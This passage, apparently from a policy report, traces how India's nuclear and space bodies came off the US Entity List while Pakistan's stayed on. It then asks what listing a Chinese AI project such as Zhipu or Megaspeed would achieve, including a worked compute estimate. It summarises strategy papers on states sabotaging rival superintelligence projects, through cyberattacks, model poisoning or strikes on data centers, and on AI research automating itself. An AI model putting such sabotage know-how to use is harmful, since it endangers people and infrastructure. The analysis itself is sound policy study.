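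The removals took effect on January 25, 2011. The US embassy's press release, *U.S. Government removes Indian organizations from ‘Entity List’* (2011), promised trade and jobs in both countries and exaggerated in saying that the nine bodies "now have access to the most sophisticated technologies." A. K. Antony, the Indian defense minister, told parliament that the DRDO's laboratories had received no licensing waiver and that American officials would still judge requests for technology case by case.

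The export lawyer Burns (2011), in *U.S. Implemented India Export Reforms Today*, described the main effect more modestly, saying that the nine organizations could now buy EAR99 goods without a license. This was new only for Bharat Dynamics and the DRDO laboratories, because ISRO's four centers had been able to do so since 2004, unless the goods were for a rocket.

But those four centers work on rockets, and a less conspicuous part of the rule helped them with that work. The Federal Register notice also removed India from three groups of countries that face extra restrictions because of nuclear, missile, or chemical and biological weapons, and put it in a group with the members of the MTCR. Before this, an American company needed a license to sell even an ordinary pump for an ISRO satellite launcher. Afterwards it needed one only if it knew that the rocket was meant to carry nuclear, chemical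 or biological weapons. Companies therefore still needed a license to sell a pump for the Agni missiles that Bharat Dynamics assembles, but not for its conventional missiles.

Removing organizations from the list did not excuse earlier unlicensed sales to them. In July 2011, six months after the removals, Commerce released a settlement in which Toll Global Forwarding, a freight company, agreed to pay $200,000 over nine unlicensed shipments of EAR99 goods. The buyers were Bharat Dynamics and the DRDO's Solid State Physics Laboratory, both by then off the list. According to ExportLawBlog's *When Will They Ever Learn?* (2011), a company that Toll had bought in 2008 made the shipments.

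### The weapons laboratory comes off

After 2011, the Department of Atomic Energy's entry was the only one left from the 1998 list. In 2018 Commerce gave India access to a license exception otherwise reserved mostly for close allies, but sellers still needed a license to send BARC even a water pump.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the end of these restrictions in a speech in Delhi on January 6, 2025, two weeks before he left office. He called it a chance to "turn the page on some of the frictions of the past", according to ThePrint's *US lifts curbs on BARC & 2 other Indian nuclear entities*. Ten days later, a rule in the Federal Register (2025) removed BARC, the Indira Gandhi Centre and Indian Rare Earths, a state company that processes minerals, from the list.

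Commerce's reasons for the removals were joint energy research and more secure supplies of critical minerals. It did not mention any new Indian concession or argue that the laboratories had changed, and it reminded exporters that India "has openly tested nuclear weapons". The same rule added a group of Chinese AI companies to the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the two decisions together, describing the additions as consequences for helping China's military and the removals as "incentives for working with the U.S."

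Removing BARC from the list mattered more as a symbol than in practice. Officials had presumed approval for ordinary sales to BARC since 2000, so sellers mainly saved the paperwork and the wait. But they now have the harder job of judging for themselves whether a sale needs a license. They still need one if they know or have reason to know that a product is for nuclear explosives or for nuclear work outside inspection, and BARC does both. Commerce told exporters to ask if they were unsure, so a cautious company might end up sending the government much the same information as before.

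### What is still listed

The January 2025 rule took three names out of the atomic energy entry and left the plants in it:

- nuclear reactors, including power plants, that are not under IAEA safeguards, except the first two at Kudankulam;
- plants for reprocessing fuel and enriching uranium;
- heavy-water plants and the ammonia plants beside them.

BARC itself is off the list, but Dhruva, the reactor on its campus that makes plutonium for weapons, is still on it. So is the breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, next to the Indira Gandhi Centre. A seller with an order from BARC therefore has to find out which facility will use the goods.

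This part of the list does not seem to have changed in 2026. In June, a copy of the US government's screening list, *Department of Atomic Energy facilities*, still included the uninspected reactors. Commerce had added one new Indian name in September 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) links the long pause in additions that followed to a US-China trade truce, so the pause is not evidence about India. When the pause ended in November 2026, all seven new names were in Southeast Asia, according to Business Standard's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (2026).

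The four Indian companies that the US de-listed in 2026 came off a Treasury sanctions list, which is separate from the Entity List (The New Indian Express, *US de-lists four Indian companies sanctioned over Russia links*, 2026).

### One objection is enough

Under *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* of the Export Administration Regulations, the interagency committee that decides who is on the Entity List, chaired by Commerce, can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its terms. The Energy Department could therefore keep a foreign nuclear laboratory on the list even if it were the only agency to object to its removal.

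Any committee member can propose a change, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. A listed body can also ask in writing for its own removal, and it gets an answer but cannot appeal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) first set out that right to ask in August 2008, so ISRO's headquarters came off the list before there was a formal way to request removal.

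An agency that loses the vote can appeal, which weakens the veto. The appeal goes first to a more senior committee, then to a review board, and finally to the president. The higher panels don't have to be unanimous. A removal the president wants will therefore probably go through, but a single objection can block a removal that no senior official cares about.

India's removals fit this pattern. In 2004 Commerce acted within eight months of the announcement, in 2005 within six weeks, in 2011 within eleven weeks and in 2025 within ten days. Commerce described its 2011 rule as "not discretionary" because it carried out what Obama and Singh had agreed. The committee doesn't publish its votes, so outsiders can't tell whether any agency resisted, or whether resistance explains why BARC stayed on the list for 16 years after the civil nuclear agreement.

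### Did trade follow?

Official statistics record trade by product and country, not by buyer, so there is no direct measure of American sales to the organizations removed from the list. The other evidence is mixed.

In March 2011 the Indian government told parliament that ISRO and the DRDO had not yet started any dealings with American agencies as a result of their removal, according to the Lok Sabha's *Removal of Indian Entities from Blacklist* (2011). This proves little, because only six weeks had passed since the rule.

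Space cooperation grew. ISRO carried American satellites under one-time waivers, and in July 2025 it launched a radar satellite it had built with NASA, on a rocket with an Indian cryogenic engine. Both kinds of launch would have been awkward while Commerce still listed the launch site, but neither shows that ISRO bought more American goods. Sales of American military aircraft to India also rose, but the State Department licenses those, and the buyers were the air force and navy, which were not on Commerce's list by then.

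Nuclear trade has been the biggest disappointment. The two governments agreed in 2019 to build six American-designed power plants in India, but American companies had not started on any of them by late 2026. The obstacle was an Indian law that let a plant's operator seek compensation from its suppliers after an accident, and taking BARC off the list did not change that law.

India has since replaced that law with the SHANTI Act, which lets private companies build and own nuclear plants, and American companies were preparing comments on the draft rules in August 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026). In July, an American official described nuclear opportunities that the two countries were still exploring, according to Pandey's *US, India Expand Defence, Civil Nuclear Cooperation, Says Senior US Official* (2026). The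 two countries' energy ministers reviewed nuclear cooperation again in September, according to Business Standard's *Power minister discusses nuclear roadmap, AI power infrastructure with US* (2026). If contracts come, they will be due more to the change in the liability law than to the delisting.

The memory of past restrictions may also hold back trade. *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits of U.S.-India Tech Cooperation* (Cromer, 2026) argues that Washington's move away from a rules-based export system is leading India to hedge against relying heavily on American technology. American suppliers were already reporting in 1999 that Indian customers thought them unreliable.

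### Did India outlast the penalty or earn its way off?

India outlasted the penalty without doing what the United States asked in June 1998. It never signed the test-ban treaty or stopped making plutonium for weapons, and none of the four removal rules mentions either demand. In April 2012, 15 months after Commerce removed the DRDO's missile laboratories from the list, India tested the long-range Agni-V, and Commerce did not put the laboratories back.

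Defenders of the removals argue that India made valuable concessions in return. India now has an export-control law and has adopted the supplier groups' lists, so its companies face the same kind of limits as European ones when they sell sensitive goods. Inspectors visit most of its power reactors, and the plutonium reactor CIRUS is shut.

These gains are real, but most of them did not come from delisting. India's reactors were running short of fuel, and it accepted inspections and closed CIRUS as part of an agreement that would let it import uranium. It would have wanted that agreement even if Commerce had never listed any Indian organizations. The inspections also constrain its weapons program less than they might seem to, because importing uranium for the civil reactors leaves more Indian uranium for the military ones.

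The removals more plausibly helped to secure India's export-control promises. The removals and the promises came at the same time, and both governments described them as parts of one exchange. India also had to change little, since it was mostly promising to go on as before.

BARC spent more than 27 years on the list, much longer than any of the financial sanctions lasted. For most of that time, though, its suppliers needed a license that officials expected to grant. India had little reason to offer much to end this requirement, and the United States had little reason to keep it once it wanted Indian help with minerals and energy.

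### Why Pakistan is still there

Commerce listed BARC and Khan Research Laboratories on the same day in 1997 and treated them alike until 2001. Since then it has removed almost all of India's old entries, while Pakistan's list has grown to more than 160 names.

Pakistan took some of the same steps as India without the same result. It passed an export-control law in 2004, a year before India did. Its power reactors are still listed even though they are open to inspectors, as the reactors at Tarapur and Rajasthan were when Commerce took them off the list in 2005. Differences in weapons don't explain the different treatment either, since the two arsenals have grown at about the same rate and India's longest-range missile flies nearly twice as far as Pakistan's.

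A. Q. Khan's exports explain a good deal more of the difference between India's treatment and Pakistan's. Khan confessed to them about three weeks after Bush announced the plan that took ISRO's headquarters off the list. In 2011 Commerce justified India's removals by citing "India's nonproliferation record", which it could not have done for Pakistan. In March 2006 Bush turned down Pakistan's request for a civil nuclear agreement like India's, saying that the two countries had different needs and histories.

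Pakistan's purchasing methods also count against it. According to the Commerce Department, its cruise missile program was still ordering through front companies in 2024, which gives officials a current reason to keep Pakistan's entries as well as an old one. The remaining Indian organizations were state bodies with known addresses, and India had agreed to let American officials visit them.

American interests explain the rest. Washington wanted India as a market, a source of minerals and a counterweight to China, and most of that depended on Indian institutions that the list covered. It also wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, but it could get that in exchange for aid, arms and a waiver of the 1998 sanctions, without changing the Entity List. Pakistan did not help its case when, as Burns noted, it responded to the 2011 removals by threatening to enlarge its nuclear arsenal.

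India's good conduct doesn't fully explain why the US removed its organizations from the list. BARC was designing nuclear weapons when Commerce listed it, and nobody claimed in 2025 that it had stopped. Pakistan's conduct, by contrast, is a sufficient reason for its listings.

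## What does the case suggest for listing a single AI project?

The rule that took BARC off the Entity List on January 16, 2025 also added ten Chinese companies, all part of Zhipu, a Beijing developer of AI models. Commerce said in the Federal Register that it listed all ten because their AI research was advancing China's military modernization. American suppliers now need a license to sell them anything subject to the EAR, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. BARC faced almost the same terms from November 1998 to March 2000.

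The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) quotes Alan Estevez, the official in charge, calling the list "a powerful tool that can be used to shape behavior". The removal of India's BARC is poor evidence for this, because BARC did not give up its weapons work. Zhipu also kept developing AI models after it was listed, and in July 2025 it released GLM-4.5, which anyone could download.

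The Indian and Pakistani record suggests that listing an AI project would do little by itself to slow it. The United States has far more leverage over AI developers than it had over Indian laboratories, because AI developers need advanced chips that American companies design. But most of that leverage comes from rules that cover whole countries, whether or not the Commerce Department has listed the buyer.

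### Proposals for stopping a rival's project

Commerce listed Zhipu for helping China's military. Some strategists worry about a different kind of project, one that could suddenly make its owner much more powerful than any rival, and their proposals mostly involve sabotage.

The best-known account of how states might stop a rival's AI project is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. They expect that if one state seemed close to building superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals would disable the project rather than risk being dominated. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their ladder of responses starts with espionage and rises through sabotage to broader hostilities. It does not include trade blacklists, though the strategy separately uses export controls to keep chips from rogue actors. *AI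 Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar ladder, with cyberattacks and model poisoning near the bottom and destroying data centers or chip supply chains near the top.

A listing would rank below the sabotage on either ladder. It is public and legal, it damages nothing, and the government that imposed it can withdraw it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) recommends "escalating interventions" that show a rival how much its project worries other states, and a listing could be an early one.

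Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that MAIM's threat of sabotage would deter rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a state that halts its own program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. They reply that the threat can still push a rival toward less risky methods and make it spend money on protection. The objection is stronger against a listing, which harms the target much less than sabotage would. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998 although they knew that sanctions much heavier than a listing would follow.

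The other objection is that a state might attack too early because it had misjudged its rival's progress. A listing is better than sabotage in this respect because officials can reverse a mistaken listing but not a strike on a data center. They may be slow to do so, as the Tata Institute's 16 months on the list show.

Some strategists would rather avoid coercion. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive action. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also prioritizes resilience, so that a country could withstand a rival reaching powerful AI first. A listing is much milder than sabotage, but it is still coercive and would not improve resilience.

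### Five questions for both cases

Whether a listing can hold back a program depends largely on five things. The table compares the Indian and Pakistani programs with Chinese developers, the only AI developers that Commerce has seriously considered listing.

| Question | India and Pakistan | Chinese AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Can officials name the buyers? | India's laboratories, yes; Pakistan's middlemen, only after the fact | The developers, yes; the companies that buy chips for them, often not |
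| Does the program need American goods? | Very little | Yes, for the most advanced chips |
| Will other suppliers join? | Not for ordinary goods | US rules cover advanced chips made abroad, but Chinese chipmakers won't join |
| Does the listing come before the capability? | No | Before the next model, but not before the current one |
| Is there a stated way off the list? | No | No |

### Naming the project

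Commerce identified Zhipu's companies more precisely than it had identified Pakistan's trading firms. The Zhipu entries include street addresses and usually room numbers, while the entries for some of the Pakistani firms gave only "Islamabad". Six of the Zhipu companies are in Beijing, four of them with offices in the same building, and the others are in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

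As in 1998, the entries cover only the companies they name. A developer can set up a new company faster than India could build a laboratory, and Commerce has suspended the rule that would have automatically covered majority-owned affiliates, including new subsidiaries.

That rule would not solve the harder problem that the company using the chips may not be the one that buys them. In November 2026 Commerce listed Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). Investigators suspected Megaspeed of routing restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had happened (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds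 Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026).

These firms are the closest AI equivalent of the companies that bought parts for Pakistan's cruise missile program. It helps that very few companies design advanced AI chips. Pakistan's middlemen bought cheap components from dozens of American companies, most of which had no reason to know one another's customers. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month, 17 months before Commerce listed it.

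### What American suppliers can withhold

By 1998 India mined its own uranium and made its own plutonium, and it could buy pumps and connectors in Europe or Japan. Chinese AI developers depend much more on American technology. The best evidence is the billions of dollars in prepayments linked to AI computing rentals in the Apex and Megaspeed case, reported in Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026). Companies would hardly pay so much for computing abroad if they could easily get the equivalent at home. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a powerful state could interrupt the supply of top AI hardware for months or even years.

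But since October 2022 Commerce has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China as a whole, so Zhipu's suppliers would have needed a license for these chips even if Commerce had never listed the company. The chips are like the nuclear-controlled pressure gauge in 1998, which nobody in India could buy, listed or not. Listing Zhipu mainly affected ordinary goods, the equivalent of the water pump.

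Sales of advanced chips to Megaspeed also required a license before the company was listed. On November 19, 2026, a new rule imposed a license requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce released the listing four days later. For advanced chips, the listing only made refusal of a license more likely.

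A listing gives some protection against later changes in policy. If the United States relaxed the country-wide rule for some chips, a listed developer would still face a presumption of denial, while its unlisted competitors could buy them.

### Other suppliers

In 1998 no other government imposed new controls on civilian goods to support the American listings, and most of the refused goods were available elsewhere. The United States no longer has to rely on other governments adopting the same rules for advanced chips. Under its foreign direct product rules, some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment are subject to the EAR. The version for advanced computing chips applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept it. A Taiwanese factory that makes an AI chip with American technology therefore needs an American license to sell it to a listed buyer,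 even if no part of the chip has ever been in the United States.

Commerce can also make a listing cover more foreign-made goods by adding a "footnote 4 designation". It did this in September 2025 to two Chinese companies involved in making high-performance computing chips, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). The Zhipu entries have no such footnote, so a foreign factory can still sell Zhipu many ordinary components that are not subject to the EAR.

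Other governments still matter for enforcement. Singaporean officials took part in the inspection of Megaspeed, and the United States would have found it hard to inspect a site in Singapore without them.

No rule can make China's own chipmakers refuse a Chinese developer, so Commerce has tried to slow the chipmakers. The January 2025 rule listed a Beijing company that was helping to develop lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. In September 2025 Commerce listed two firms for buying American chipmaking equipment for SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, parts of which were already listed. Front companies were buying for listed chipmakers much as they had for Pakistan's missile program.

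### Before or after the capability

By the time of the 1998 list, India already had everything it needed to build warheads. Zhipu was also an established developer by January 2025. But a late listing could matter more in AI than it did for nuclear weapons. India kept making plutonium in a reactor it had started up in 1985, while an AI developer needs more and better chips for each new generation of models to keep up, so a listing that comes too late to affect one model could still affect later ones.

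Listing a project cannot affect a model that is already finished. A trained model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and copying them costs almost nothing. If the developer publishes the weights, as Zhipu has done, people anywhere can keep using the model whatever happens to the company.

Timing also depends on how fast officials act. The authorities opened the Megaspeed investigation in 2024, and Commerce listed the company in November 2026. According to Stan (2026), *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, an American committee approved adding DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, and more than 100 other firms in 2025. By June 2026 the Trump administration had still not listed them because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. DeepSeek was not among the seven names Commerce added in November.

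That pace would be a serious problem with the kind of project Hendrycks and Khoja fear most, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks this could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, any listing would come too late. Even on the slower estimate, officials would have to list the project at the first warning signs, when the evidence would be weakest and the argument against offending a major power strongest.

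### A way off the list

When Commerce listed the Indian laboratories, it did not say what they would have to do to get off the list. Indian organizations came off it when Washington wanted India as a partner, and Commerce attached no condition to BARC's removal. The Zhipu rule sets no condition for removal either.

A listed company can ask for its own removal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) estimates that preparing a request takes 15 hours. Getting the committee's unanimous approval is much harder. Removal can happen quickly when the listed party has something to fix and an American company behind it. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025), a Chinese news report, says that the bureau cleared Arrow Electronics, an American distributor, to resume normal business ten days after the bureau had acted. One Chinese entity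 came off the list that November.

An AI project would be harder to clear, because officials would need to know what it had stopped doing. Commerce could rely on the IAEA's inspectors for India's civil reactors, but no comparable body inspects AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments could eventually verify where chips are and use AI to help inspect data centers, and they call early work on this promising. Until such verification exists, a government could promise to lift a listing if a project stopped automating its research, but it would have little way to check whether the project had stopped.

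A clear condition would still be an improvement on 1998, though it might not be enough. The 1992 sanctions on ISRO and Russia's Glavkosmos set a clear condition, but Russia kept to the rocket-engine deal until the United States offered it better business.

In their trade truce, the United States and China have been bargaining over lists in a way that Talbott and Singh never did. The United States has suspended its rule on majority-owned affiliates until January 10, 2027. China has suspended its own measures against 11 American entities for two months from November 10, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026), so the two suspensions end at almost the same time. But such a deal covers many companies at once, regardless of what any one of them has done, so a developer that expected to come off the list through a trade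 agreement would have no reason to change its research.

### A hypothetical project

Suppose a Chinese company runs a project that American officials believe is close to automating AI research. The project has three sources of computing power, measured here in units of one Nvidia H100, an advanced American-designed chip:

- 10,000 H100s that it owns;
- 3,000 H100s that it rents from a data center in Malaysia;
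- 20,000 Chinese chips, each half as powerful as an H100, which count as 10,000.

The total is 23,000 units. The project also starts from free downloaded models, and its engineers use American models over the internet. Now Commerce lists the project on the same terms as Zhipu.

| What the project uses | Share of its computing | Effect of the listing | Effect of other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s it owns | 43% | It keeps them, but repairs and spare parts need a license | New ones already needed a license |
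| H100s it rents | 13% | None | Suppliers of chips to a data center that rents it more than about 760 H100s need a license |
| Chinese chips | 43% | None | Controls on chipmaking equipment may limit supply |
| Downloaded models | – | None | None |
| American models online | – | None | None; the provider can refuse service |

Commerce cannot take back chips that the project already owns. Listed Indian laboratories mostly lost services and information, and the project would too. An American company would need a license to send an engineer with spare parts or to supply unpublished software. If 5% of the chips failed each year and the project couldn't replace any, it would lose 500 chips a year, or about 2% of its total computing.

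**Rented chips.** For many years the United States did not treat renting out computing power as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note from the law firm Wiley, traces this to an official 2009 opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. Listing a company therefore did not restrict its renting of computing power. The November 2026 rule closed much of this gap, but by country. It applies to data centers that provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, whether or not those companies are on the Entity List.

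"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the scale that Commerce uses to rate chips. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, well below the 2,048 similarly rated chips that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. The rule adds linked sites together, so splitting the work among them would not avoid the threshold. It also covers chips that a data center bought for another purpose and later used for such a customer. Data centers that were already serving these customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

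If the Malaysian data center could not get a license, the project could still rent about 760 chips there, and perhaps more from unconnected companies. It would lose about 2,240 chips, or 10% of its computing.

Listing the project would not affect its supply of Chinese chips, which provide 43% of its computing. To reduce that supply, Commerce would have to restrict the chipmaker and its suppliers, as it did with Fudan and the firms buying for SMIC. The project itself may therefore not be the most useful organization to list.

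The EAR generally do not cover software and information that anyone can download, so the project could keep using published models. These include Zhipu's own, so even a project cut off from every American supplier could start from a capable model. But it would lack the computing power to run many copies of that model or to train a better one.

A listing would not stop the engineers from using American models over the internet either. The bureau has long held that a company does not export software when it lets foreigners use a program on its American servers without downloading it, and the new rule narrowed that view without overturning it. The engineers could use the models' answers to help train their own model unless the American company stopped them.

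The listing does cover an unpublished model that an American company might send to the project. A January 2025 rule separately controlled the weights of some advanced models, but the government never enforced that control and the November rule removed it. Unpublished weights would presumably now count as ordinary items, which most buyers can receive without a license but a company listed on the same terms as Zhipu cannot.

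Across repairs and rentals, the project would lose about 2,740 units, or 12% of its computing, in the first year. A training run that used all of its computing for six months would take about three and a half weeks longer. Only about a sixth of the loss would come from the listing. These figures are invented and ignore the difficulty of training one model on different kinds of chips, but changing them moderately would not change the main result. The listing matters much less than the country-wide rules, and neither affects the chips the project buys at home.

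### Would the 1998 design help?

The 1998 rule had three features that someone designing a listing for this project might copy.

**Naming subordinates** would let Commerce list the AI laboratory without listing its parent, which might also run shops, hospitals or a payment system. This would avoid some of the unnecessary listings of 1998, which included a food laboratory and an institute of mathematics. But the parent could quickly move the researchers and chips to a sister company. In 2001, Commerce listed a category of Indian reactors instead of each site, and that approach might work better. An AI version could cover any data center the project uses, though sellers would have to find out for themselves which ones those were.

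**Sorting buyers into classes** would help if Commerce put the project in the right class. An AI company looks most like the private firms in the company class. But that class's exception for existing business would protect the project's established suppliers, the ones it would most want to keep, so an AI version of the exception would have to exclude advanced chips.

The military class is a better model for an AI project. It did not restrict EAR99 goods, such as desk lamps, which are not on the Commerce Control List. It was a poor fit for a uranium enrichment plant, but it would suit a project that depends on a few controlled goods, such as advanced chips.

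The refusals in 1998 and the cost to American suppliers came mainly from including ordinary goods, most of which listed buyers found elsewhere. An AI project could just as easily buy its cooling pumps and cables in Germany or at home. Unpublished software and model weights are exceptions because they have no close substitutes, and Commerce would lose track of them if it copied the military class exactly. An entry could cover controlled items, unpublished software and model weights, and leave out ordinary goods.

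### Where the comparison breaks down

The Indian and Pakistani record may understate what a listing could do to an AI project, because delay matters more in AI. The harshest terms left India with at most about nine fewer warheads. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics of MAIM, think the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. In a race that close, a delay of three and a half weeks could matter, and one of several months could decide who wins. If AI research begins to speed itself up, a week lost near the start would matter more than a week lost later.

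Delay also has a drawback for the listing state. Import denials helped India finish technologies it could nearly build already, and Chinese companies are already making AI chips. A listing could give them customers who would otherwise have bought American chips. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the dispute over MAIM as one about whether states would attack data centers and energy infrastructure. The 1998 case is most informative about the slower effect on a rival's chip industry, which gets less attention.

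An AI listing would also be harder to use well because outsiders may be unable to tell whether a project is close to a dangerous capability. Seismographs around the world can detect a nuclear explosion, by contrast, and India and Pakistan both announced their tests. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, argues that sudden advances could catch states by surprise. Commerce would probably have to rely on intelligence it could not publish, as it did with Pakistan's suppliers, and would face the same complaint that it was acting on suspicion.

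The project's home country could also retaliate. India could do so only in small ways, but China can do much more. In April 2025 it put 16 American entities on its export-control list, a measure it has suspended for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It has also suspended, until January 27, 2027, a near-ban on exporting dual-use items related to gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Gallium and germanium are used in semiconductors, so that ban could hurt the American chip industry.

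These threats have probably protected Chinese companies already, and the clearest sign is the administration's reluctance to list DeepSeek. In June 2026 the Pentagon expanded a separate list of Chinese companies, which tested the stability that the two countries' leaders had reached at a summit, according to Shi (2026), in *How will the Pentagon's expanded blacklist of Chinese firms affect Xi's US visit?*. Less than two weeks later, China added ten American entities to its export-control list (Xiong, 2026, *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list*). China cited national security, so the timing does not prove retaliation.

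China could use the same method against an American AI project. Listing the project directly would achieve little, because an AI laboratory doesn't buy much gallium. China would have to cut off the companies that make the laboratory's chips, just as Commerce has to target chipmakers to limit a Chinese project's domestic supply.
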